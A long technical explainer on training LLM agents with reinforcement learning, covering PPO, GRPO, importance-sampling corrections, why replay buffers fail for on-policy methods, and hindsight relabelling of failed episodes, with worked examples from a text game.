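# Why on-policy fine-tuning limits LLM agents, and what off-policy actor-critic methods could change

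## How is a language model trained as an agent by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A chatbot trained this way gives one answer to each prompt and receives one reward for it. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train LLM agents, which are language models that act over several turns in an environment such as a game, a web shop or a command line. On each turn, the agent reads an observation and produces an action.

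Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Both collect a batch of fresh behaviour from the model, learn from it and then discard it. Research on robots and games also uses off-policy actor-critic methods, which store old behaviour and learn from it repeatedly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the work on language models by type of algorithm and finds off-policy actor-critic training largely unexplored.

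### The agent loop in a small text world

*SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model in Playground-Text, a game whose goals, observations and commands are all short texts. A prompt might set the goal "Grow green mouse then grow blue rose" and list the scene's contents: a green mouse, a blue lion, a blue rose, a red rose, green water and red food. It also states what the agent is standing on, what it is holding and what it has grown so far. The agent can go to an object, grasp it or release it. It grows plants by bringing them water, and animals by bringing them water or food.

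At each step, the model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each available command, and the program draws one command at random according to those probabilities. The game carries out the command and returns a new observation and a reward. This repeats until the episode ends. The record of observations, actions and rewards is called a rollout, or trajectory.

One way to succeed here is to carry the food to the mouse and then the water to the rose, which takes perhaps seven or eight commands. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. An agent that feeds the mouse but never brings water to the rose therefore gets a total reward of 0, the same as an agent that wanders about. Of the game's 8,470 tasks, 98% likewise require the agent to do two things in a fixed order.

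Agent training differs from chatbot training in what determines the next situation. When a chatbot writes an answer, the next situation is the old text plus one more token (a word or piece of a word). *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's case as an outer loop, in which the environment determines what happens next by rules the model does not know. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes preference training of a chatbot as a decision problem with a single step, and an agent's problem as one with many steps.

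Playground-Text also makes learning easier by including everything relevant in each observation. Most environments provide less information. In the example text game in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent goes south and reads only that it is now in front of a garden, so it has to act on the whole history of the episode. "Situation" below means the text in the model's context when it chooses an action.

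### Returns, values and advantages

A **policy**, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$. Here the policy is the language model itself. Training tries to raise the expected **return**, the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The **discount factor** $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gaven and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a success on the eighth command is worth $0.99^7 \approx 0.93$ at the start of the episode.

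Three further quantities describe how good things look under a given policy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define them in the standard way:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s, a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

$V$ is the average return if the agent follows the policy from situation $s$. In Playground-Text, which has a single reward of 1 and a discount close to 1, $V$ is roughly the chance of success from $s$. $Q$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows the policy. The **advantage** $A = Q - V$ is how much better $a$ is than what the policy does on average in $s$.

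Nobody knows these values in advance, so a second learned function, the **critic**, estimates them. The obvious way to train it is to wait for the episode to end and move the prediction towards the return that actually followed. The other way uses the **temporal-difference error**:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the reward just received, plus the discounted prediction for the next situation, minus the prediction for the present one. Suppose the critic predicts 0.40 when the agent stands beside the food with empty hands, and 0.60 when it holds the food. If the agent grasps the food and receives a reward of 0, then $\delta_t = 0 + 0.99 \times 0.60 - 0.40 = 0.194$, which is positive because the step went better than the critic predicted. The simplest learning rule, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls TD(0), then raises $V(s_t)$ by a small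 fraction of $\delta_t$.

Training the critic this way, towards a target that includes its own estimate of a later situation, is called **bootstrapping**. It lets the critic learn from a single step, without the rest of the episode. But if the estimate of 0.60 was wrong, the error spreads to the earlier situation.

The temporal-difference error doubles as an estimate of the advantage of the action just taken, and a correct one on average if the critic is right. If the critic is wrong, the estimate has a bias. Schulman and colleagues therefore blend short-range and long-range estimates with a second parameter, $\lambda$:

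$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step error remains, which has little noise but is biased by the critic's mistakes. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's predictions for later situations cancel out, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. That estimate is noisy, but a bad critic does not bias it. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more data averages noise away, while a biased estimate can lead training to a poor policy however much data there is.

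### The policy gradient and PPO

The **policy gradient** is the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected return rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\big].$$

The first factor is the change in weights that makes action $a$ more probable. The second sets the size and sign of that change. Actions that do better than the policy's average become more likely, and those that do worse become less likely.

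The formula doesn't require a model of the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) shows why. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and of the environment's responses. The environment's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they vanish from the gradient of the logarithm. However, the expectation in the formula is over situations that the *current* policy visits and actions that it samples. One gradient step changes the policy, so the batch is then, strictly speaking, out of date.

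Using each batch for one step is wasteful, and using it for many is dangerous. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps on the same trajectories often produce destructively large changes to the policy. PPO is their compromise. It keeps track of the importance ratio, the probability that the current policy gives an action divided by the probability that the data-collecting policy, written $\mu$, gave it,

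$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and maximises a clipped objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a command had probability 0.30 when the agent chose it, the objective rewards raising that probability to at most 0.36 when the advantage is positive, and lowering it to no less than 0.24 when the advantage is negative. Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided, so the full penalty still applies when the policy has moved in the wrong direction.

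On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor any other penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. The policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, so these scores are weak evidence about language models, but the same method was later used to train them.

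In each round of PPO, the current policy collects a batch of experience, the critic helps compute an advantage for each action, and the optimiser makes several passes over the batch. PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy. Gaven and colleagues' PPO baseline collected 2,048 steps per round and went over them 16 times in minibatches of 256, for a total of 128 gradient steps.

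The critic in PPO is usually a $V$. Carta and colleagues built theirs as a small extra network on top of the language model that outputs a single number. The optimiser fits it to the returns in the fresh batch by minimising squared error. Its predictions serve as a **baseline**, so that each episode is judged by how much better it did than expected from a given state, not just by whether it succeeded. This removes much of the noise from the gradient. The critic does not choose commands or estimate the value of commands that the agent never tried.

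### GRPO: a group average in place of the critic

For a language model, even that modest critic is expensive. It is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, adds that a reward arriving only on the last token makes it hard to learn accurate values for all the tokens before. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean:

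$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The rest is nearly the same as PPO, including the probability ratio and the clipping. The original version also adds a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the mouse-and-rose goal from the same starting scene, and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

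*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) explains that every token in a trajectory shares that one advantage. This is crude but workable for a mathematics answer. But if an agent feeds the mouse correctly and then fails at a later step, the feeding is penalised as much as the mistake. In *Turn-PPO* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on a shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle. GRPO runs often collapsed abruptly on both tasks, while PPO, which uses a learned critic, was more stable. The evidence is limited to two tasks and small models, but it fits the mechanism, since a single score gives less information about each step in a longer episode.

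### On-policy, off-policy, and two jobs for a critic

A method is **on-policy** if it learns only from data that the current policy generated. It is **off-policy** if it can also learn from data that another policy generated, such as an earlier version of the same model, a different model or a human player. The policy that generated the data is called the **behaviour policy**.

Sources disagree on whether PPO is on-policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) classes it as on-policy. Li and colleagues list PPO-style methods as off-policy, presumably because every gradient step after the first uses data from a slightly older policy. "Near-on-policy" is the fairest description, because the ratio corrects for a small mismatch and clipping removes the incentive to increase it, but PPO was not designed for data from hundreds of updates ago.

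An **actor-critic** method is any method that trains a policy (the actor) with the help of a learned value function (the critic). PPO is one, so the differences that matter for LLM agents are what the critic learns from and how the actor uses the critic, rather than whether a method has a critic at all.

PPO's critic learns from the latest batch and scores situations. The actor learns from the outcomes of the actions it took, and the critic only adjusts the baseline those outcomes are compared with. In the off-policy methods discussed here, the critic is a $Q$, which scores each action in a situation. It learns by bootstrapping from single recorded steps, whichever policy took them. The actor then shifts probability towards the actions that the critic rates highly, including actions never tried in that situation. Soft actor-critic, which Gaven and colleagues adapted to language models, works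 this way.

Errors in this second kind of critic do more harm because the actor follows its $Q$. A poor $Q$ pushes the actor in the wrong direction, whereas a poor critic in PPO mostly makes the gradient noisier when $\lambda$ is near 1 (Gaven and colleagues used 0.99 for their PPO baseline).

### What counts as one action

So far an action has been a whole command. But a language model produces "Go to red food" one token at a time, so we can equally well treat each token as an action. *SeeUPO* (2026) divides the field into these two views. In the **token-level** view, the situation is all the text so far and the action is the next token. In the **environment-level** view (also called sequence-level or turn-level), the action is the complete command or message, and the situation changes only when the environment responds.

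Both views describe the same model, because the probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{|a|} \pi_\theta(w_j \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}).$$

They pose different learning problems because the choice determines both the horizon (the number of decisions between the start and the reward) and the number of options at each decision. A choice that shortens the horizon increases the number of options at each decision.

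At the token level, the model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, about 128,000 entries for Llama 3, and the horizon is the number of tokens in the episode. An episode of eight commands, each five tokens long, has 40 decisions. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each command, as many current agents do, the episode has more than 4,000 decisions, nearly all of which leave the environment unchanged. *Let It Flow* (2025) gives this as its reason for grouping tokens into chunks, each ending with a tool call or the end of the task.

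At the environment level, the horizon shrinks to eight steps, but there are far more possible actions at each step. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the number as $|\mathcal{V}|^{|a|}$, the vocabulary size raised to the length of the action in tokens. For a five-token action, that is about $3 \times 10^{25}$ possible strings.

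Playground-Text avoids the explosion because the game accepts only a short list of commands, about eight in a scene with six objects. Following the method of Carta and colleagues, the program computes the model's probability for each command and rescales these probabilities so that they sum to one. This requires a pass through the language model for every candidate command at every step. Carta and colleagues made this manageable by spreading the candidates over several copies of the model.

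*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves that both views assign an episode the same return if $\gamma = 1$ and the rewards and stopping rules agree. The returns differ when every token is discounted by a factor below 1, and Wen and colleagues show that the gap widens as actions get longer. At 0.99 per token, a reward 4,000 tokens away adds almost nothing to the return. Wen and colleagues' remedy is to discount only between actions. Most language-model training sets $\gamma$ to 1.

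Researchers disagree about whether a critic should work at the level of tokens or whole turns. Wen and colleagues favour tokens because credit for a whole command does not single out the word that mattered, for example when "Walk to kitchen" is right and the other candidates differ only in the last word. Li and colleagues favour turns. The text grows by one token at a time within a response, and then a whole block arrives from the environment. They argue that a critic trained across both kinds of step drifts towards an average that fits neither. Both groups may well be right, since Wen's agent issues terse commands and Li's writes at length between observations.

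For a critic that steers the actor, the number of possible actions matters more than either argument. If the agent chooses from a list of eight commands, a program can compute $Q(s,a)$ for each one and compare the values, but an agent that writes its own code or search queries has no such list.

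## Why can PPO not simply learn from a replay buffer?

A replay buffer stores past steps or episodes so that an algorithm can reuse them many times. PPO would run with one, but it would compute the gradient for the wrong policy. An exact correction exists, but it becomes useless over the thousands of tokens in an agent's episode. PPO uses a partial correction, which works only while the policy has barely changed since it generated the data.

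### Reweighting old behaviour

The policy gradient is an average over what the current policy $\pi$ does, but a replay buffer holds what an older policy $\mu$ did. Suppose the old policy started the mouse-and-rose task by going to the food in 80% of episodes and to the water in 20%, while the current policy goes to each half the time. Of 100 stored episodes, 80 start with the food, so a plain average gives them too much weight.

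Importance sampling repairs this by weighting each record by its importance ratio. A food start gets $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and a water start gets $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, so the 80 records and the 20 records each count as 50. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\, f(a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[f(a)]$$

for any quantity $f$, provided that $\mu$ gave some probability to every action that $\pi$ might take. No weight can make up for an action that the old policy never tried.

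Leaving out the ratios does more damage than this example shows. On fresh data, an advantage that is the same for every action in a situation has no effect on average, because the updates for the different actions cancel. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that they don't cancel on old data without the ratios. The update then pulls the current policy back towards the old one where the average advantage is positive, and pushes it away where the average is negative.

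They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For 40 updates, all the training answers came from the model's initial weights. Without ratios, accuracy fell from 8.2% to 0.2%. With ratios capped at 2, it rose to 20.9%. Training on fresh answers instead raised it to 46.5%. The test set had only 64 problems, but these gaps are too large to be noise.

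### How the ratios multiply

An agent's episode is a chain of actions, and the chance of reaching the tenth depends on the nine before it. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy took it, so its probabilities cancel, and the weight for step $t$ is a product of policy ratios:

$$w_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_t w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

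*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased when each token is an action. Its variance is a problem, though, because a product of many numbers close to 1 can be far from 1.

The usual measure of the damage is the **effective sample size**, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, apply to language models:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

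The effective sample size is roughly the number of fresh episodes that would give a gradient as noisy as the weighted one. It equals $N$ when $N$ episodes all have the same weight, and it is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest.

Suppose that the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.05. A token that had probability 0.30 now typically has about 0.285 or 0.315, well within PPO's clipping range. Suppose also that these log-ratios are independent and normally distributed. Over $T$ tokens their variances add up to $0.0025T$. The weights have to average 1, which fixes the mean of $\log w$ at $-0.00125T$. The average squared weight is then $e^{0.0025T}$, and the effective share of the samples is

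$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{N} \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-0.0025T}.$$

| Tokens in the episode | Effective share of samples |
|---|---|
| 40 (eight commands of five tokens) | 90% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 4,040 (the eight commands, each after 500 tokens of reasoning) | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 70 billion |

The effective sample size of a real batch cannot fall below 1, so in the last two rows a single episode would usually determine the whole update. The share also depends strongly on how far the policy has moved. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.1 quadruples the exponent, which reduces the share at 1,000 tokens from 8% to 0.005%.

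The 0.05 is only an illustration, and real log-ratios do not all have the same spread. The independence assumption is less worrying. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, points out that after subtracting each log-ratio's expected value, the remainders are uncorrelated from step to step even if they are not independent. The variance of their sum therefore still grows roughly linearly with length, and the variance of the product of the ratios grows exponentially.

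Assuming a normal distribution gives estimates that are too optimistic. Li, Zhou and Lan derived the same formula and compared it with training logs from Qwen3-1.7B. The effective share, computed from single-token ratios, fell below one half at update 11, not at update 14 as the formula predicted. In measurements on the smaller model, most token probabilities hardly changed, but a few changed a lot and produced extreme weights, which may explain the earlier drop.

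Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with data ten updates old, using a single ratio for each whole answer, capped at 8. The effective sample size shrank first. Then the policy moved abruptly away from the one that had generated the data, and reward and test accuracy dropped sharply. This order fits the variance explanation but does not establish that variance was the cause.

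### One ratio per token

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by keeping only its last factor, the ratio for the current token. In the worked example this keeps the effective share at 99.75% for an episode of any length. The price becomes clear when the full weight is split in two, as both Siboni and *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) do:

$$w_t = \underbrace{\frac{d_\pi(s_t)}{d_\mu(s_t)}}_{\text{situation}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{action}}.$$

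Here $d_\pi(s_t)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches situation $s_t$ at step $t$. PPO sets the first factor to 1, so it corrects for what the current policy would do in a situation but not for how often that policy would reach the situation.

The split is exact for any agent whose context records the whole episode, because only one sequence of events leads to each context. Playground-Text prompts show only the current state of the game, so several sequences of events can lead to the same prompt. In that case, the product of ratios matches the first factor only on average.

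*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) uses a two-token example to show how misleading a single token's ratio can be. In a similar example for the text game, suppose the old policy started by walking to the blue lion in half of its episodes, the current policy does so in one of every thousand, and both behave identically after that first move. Every later step in those episodes has a ratio of exactly 1, so PPO treats it as fresh data, even though its correct weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

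This shortcut is older than language models. *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients* (2020) says that it reduces variance but leaves a bias that more data does not remove. If a policy could choose its action in each situation separately, weighting the situations wrongly would not change which policy is best. But a language model uses the same weights in every situation, so training on situations it no longer meets can alter its behaviour in those it does. In *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019), Liu, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the missing factor directly. Their policies were substantially better than those from a method that ignored it, both on a pole-balancing task and in a simulator of HIV treatment.

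However, many successful off-policy actor-critic algorithms also leave the distribution of situations uncorrected, including DDPG, a standard method for continuous control. This omission causes error, but it cannot be the whole reason PPO fails with a replay buffer.

Siboni measured the trade-off in a toy problem with four tokens and sequences of length six, small enough to calculate everything exactly. For two policies that had drifted well apart, PPO's gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The full correction had no bias, but its mean squared error was about ten times PPO's. Raising the missing factor to the power 0.25 gave a cosine similarity of 0.53 and a mean squared error about a third lower than PPO's. In later training runs on scheduling problems, applying the correction for a short time sped up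 early learning when PPO reused its data heavily, but applying it throughout training made no difference or made results worse.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) finds that the single-token ratio often works for language models trained on fresh data. When each batch waited in a buffer for just two training steps, training with the same ratio became unstable and sometimes collapsed.

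### What clipping does to old data

PPO's other safeguard is the clip. Inside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, each action pushes on the policy with a weight equal to its ratio. Outside it, the effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

| Advantage | Ratio | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | None |
| Positive | Below 0.8 | Raises the action's probability, with a weight equal to the ratio |
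| Negative | Below 0.8 | None |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | Lowers the action's probability, with a weight equal to the ratio |

PPO's clipping rules suit fresh data but work poorly on old data. PPO ignores good actions that have since become much more likely and bad actions that have become much less likely. A good action that has become rare might be the most useful record in the buffer, but if its probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.03, it gets only a tenth of its normal weight. A bad action whose probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.60 gets twelve times its normal weight, so some implementations add a second limit on this weight, such as 3 in the training library verl. As data ages, more of it falls into these categories, and clipping discards or distorts it without correcting it.

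Clipping also fails to keep the policy close to the old one. When PPO starts on a new batch, every ratio is 1, so the first gradient step is never clipped. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that a large first step can move the policy far from the old one, and clipping cannot bring it back.

Later steps can also push ratios further out of range. A clipped action contributes no gradient, but gradients from other actions can still move its ratio because all actions share the same network. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found maximum ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, despite an upper limit of 1.2. Across about a million samples, the overall gradient pushed out-of-range actions further out in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. They also prove that bounding the sampled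 action's ratio would not be enough to limit the change in the policy, since that action can keep its probability of 0.30 while another's falls from 0.35 to zero. Their experiments used small networks, but neither argument depends on network size.

Another problem is which policy supplies the "old" probabilities in the denominator of PPO's ratio. Many programs compute them from the trainer's own weights just before each batch. This makes little difference on fresh data, but on replayed data it means that every ratio starts at 1, however old the data is, and the clip limits only how far the policy moves in the current round.

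Li, Zhou and Lan tried this with the frozen Countdown data. They measured how far each trained model ended up from one trained on fresh data, in multiples of the normal distance between two fresh-data runs. PPO with this denominator ended up 699 times as far away, with an accuracy of zero. That distance was no better than the 534 times they found without clipping. Their own method, which takes the denominator from the weights that generated the data, came within 1.9 times the normal distance. It also includes other corrections, so the denominator may not explain all of the improvement.

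### Stored advantages describe an older policy

Even perfect ratios would not correct the advantage estimates. The policy gradient requires $A^\pi$, the advantage under the *current* policy, but the estimates in a buffer are based on what the old policy did.

GRPO gives the simplest example. In the previous section's group of eight attempts, two succeeded, so each success had an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Suppose the agent now succeeds seven times out of eight. By the same formula, a success should get only +0.38 and a failure −2.65. Replaying the stored advantages would therefore reinforce successes too strongly and penalize failures too weakly. The agent would still learn nothing from replaying a group of eight failures, because every advantage in it is zero.

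PPO can do a little better, since its current critic can recompute $V(s)$ for each stored situation. But the recorded return still depends on what the old policy did next. Suppose the agent once fed the mouse correctly, then wandered off and got a return of 0. The current policy nearly always goes on to water the rose, so feeding the mouse is now worth about 0.9. If the critic values the situation before the feeding at 0.8, the true advantage is +0.1, but the recorded return gives −0.8. PPO would then make feeding the mouse less likely, even though it was correct, because the old policy made a mistake afterwards.

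Correcting the old return requires importance ratios for all the later actions, which brings back the product of ratios and its variance. PPO is based on an exact formula for policy improvement that uses the old advantages, but Siboni shows that this formula also requires the full product. Off-policy actor-critic methods could avoid this problem with a critic that bootstraps from single steps, because such a critic does not depend on how the old episode ended.

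### Several passes over one batch, or a buffer

PPO does reuse data. Gaven and colleagues' baseline, for example, makes 16 passes over each batch. But the ratio then has to correct only for the small policy shift that, as Yang and colleagues note, builds up within one batch. PPO computes the advantages once per batch, before the first pass, and they go slightly out of date with each pass. Every ratio returns to 1 when the next batch starts.

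With a replay buffer, that reset never happens. If Gaven and colleagues' PPO baseline, with its 2,048 steps and 128 gradient updates per round, kept the latest 100,000 steps, the oldest data would be about 49 rounds, or some 6,200 gradient updates, out of date. If each round changed the log-ratios by a standard deviation of 0.05, in random directions, their variance per token would grow to $49 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.12$. The effective share for an episode of only 40 tokens would drop from 90% to under 1%. Assuming random directions is optimistic, since a policy that keeps moving the same way drifts faster. A relabelled episode is even further off-policy, because the old policy chose its actions with a different goal in the prompt.

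ACER, another actor-critic method, does learn from a replay buffer. Schulman and colleagues compared it with PPO on 49 Atari games. PPO had the higher average reward over the whole of training in 30 games and ACER in 18, but at the end of training ACER was ahead in 28 and PPO in 19. However, ACER caps its ratios and corrects the resulting bias with a term that sums over every possible action. This is feasible in an Atari game, which has at most 18 actions, but an agent that writes free text has far too many possible actions to sum over.

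### Training is already slightly off-policy

In large-scale training, even newly generated data is rarely exactly on-policy. One program, the rollout engine, generates text quickly, and a separate program computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they perform the arithmetic in different orders and at different precisions, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that nominally on-policy rollouts are off-policy for the trainer. The common remedy adds another ratio for each token, which again does not correct the distribution of situations.

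Most of these differences are tiny, but a few are large. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports individual tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the rollout engine and as little as 0.01 in the trainer, while the probabilities of other tokens in the same sequence differed by about 0.001. It also reports that one or a handful of these tokens often triggered a collapse. The model's developers now filter out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two programs.

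Large systems add a second source of mismatch by design. Agent episodes vary greatly in length, so if the trainer waits for a whole batch, much of the hardware sits idle until the slowest episode ends. **Asynchronous** training avoids this wait by letting the trainer keep updating while the rollout engine generates with older weights. The **policy lag** is the number of updates between the two sets of weights. In *LlamaRL* (2025), a system for training large models, the lag may be a single update.

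Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two sources exactly. If $q$ is the rollout engine's probability and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the trainer's probability at the weights that the engine was using, then

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical difference}}.$$

The numerical part stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training with a rollout engine that used low-precision 8-bit arithmetic. Uncorrected training with this engine reached 26.4% on Countdown, compared with 46.5% with the ordinary engine, and simple corrections closed nearly all of the gap. The lag part grew a hundredfold over 40 updates when the engine kept its initial weights, because the trainer's weights kept moving away from them. Any bias that the lag leaves in one update moves the policy further, which increases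 the next lag. When the researchers multiplied the number of updates by the learning rate, runs at half the learning rate followed the same curve as the others, so a lag of eight updates can be mild in one system and serious in another.

Lag is also harder to define for agents, since the engine may receive new weights in the middle of an episode. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, average the lag over tokens. Suppose version 100 of a model writes the first half of an episode's tokens, version 103 writes the second half, and the trainer uses the episode when the model is at version 107. The average lag is 5.5 updates: 1.5 from generation and 4 from the finished episode's wait in a queue. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B on mathematics, a higher limit on lag slowed early learning, most visibly at a limit of eight.

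The correction is harder to compute when several versions of the weights contribute to an episode. The rollout engine can record its own probabilities as it generates the episode, but to compute $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the trainer must run each of those versions. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, consider storing them all infeasible. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) adds that without the right $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the two parts of the ratio no longer separate lag from numerical difference, so a limit meant for one also affects the other.

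GRPO also has to wait for the last attempt in a group to finish before it can compute the group's mean, and the quicker attempts grow stale in the meantime. When Hou and colleagues asynchronously trained a 30-billion-parameter model that used Python as a tool, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, but a stricter rule for masking tokens kept it stable.

These systems mostly deal with lags of a few updates, whereas a replay buffer would hold data hundreds or thousands of updates old. Ritter and colleagues trained successfully on data up to 400 gradient updates old, but they replaced GRPO's objective and emptied their buffer each time the rollout engine received new weights.

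## Why does relabelling failed attempts call for off-policy learning?

An episode becomes off-policy as soon as the training program changes the goal in its prompt, even if the agent finished it only a second ago. Researchers want to change goals because the agent otherwise learns so little from failures. In Playground-Text, for example, completing half of a two-part task earns no reward. But that half may be a complete task in its own right, so a program can relabel the failed episode as a success at that task. On-policy algorithms can use relabelled episodes if they correct for the change of goal or accept a bias, while an off-policy critic needs no such correction.

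### Hindsight experience replay

The standard method is **hindsight experience replay** (HER), from the 2017 paper of that name by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues. It requires a policy and a critic that take the goal as input, a reward function that can score any step for any goal, and a way to find a goal that a given situation satisfies. After each episode, the program stores every step with the original goal, then stores it again with one or more goals that the agent achieved, recalculating the reward for each.

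Suppose the prompt sets the goal "Grow green mouse then grow blue rose". The agent goes to the water, grasps it, carries it to the rose and releases it. The rose grows, but the agent never feeds the mouse, so its return is 0. HER keeps that record and adds a copy in which every prompt has the goal "Grow blue rose" and the fourth command earns a reward of 1. The commands and the game's responses are the same in both records.

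The simplest way to choose a new goal, the "final" strategy, is to use one that the last situation of the episode satisfies. For each step, the "future" strategy picks $k$ random situations from later in the same episode and uses the goals they satisfy. The walk to the water could then get the goal of holding the water as well as the goal of growing the rose, if the game recognises both. This strategy uses only later situations because a step cannot help bring about what the agent did before it.

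Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a distant target, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was in the right place. The off-policy algorithm DDPG solved none of the tasks on its own but nearly mastered all three with HER. The "future" strategy with $k$ equal to 4 or 8 worked best, and it was the only strategy that came close to solving the sliding task.

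In one toy problem, the agent must turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit per step. Q-learning with a neural network solved this for strings of at most 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. With 50 bits there are about $10^{15}$ possible strings, so an untrained agent would practically never reach the target by chance. HER helps because, after relabelling, every episode reaches some target.

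These algorithms can learn from the altered records because of how they train the critic. For a recorded step from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, the critic's training target under a new goal $g'$ is

$$r(s,a,g') + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b,g').$$

The record supplies $s$, $a$ and $s'$. The original goal affected which action the agent chose, but not how the environment responded. The algorithm chooses the next action $b$ for the new goal instead of taking it from the record. (DDPG uses the actor's choice in place of the maximum.) The update does not use the probability with which the agent originally chose $a$, so it needs no importance ratio.

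### The same commands under two goals

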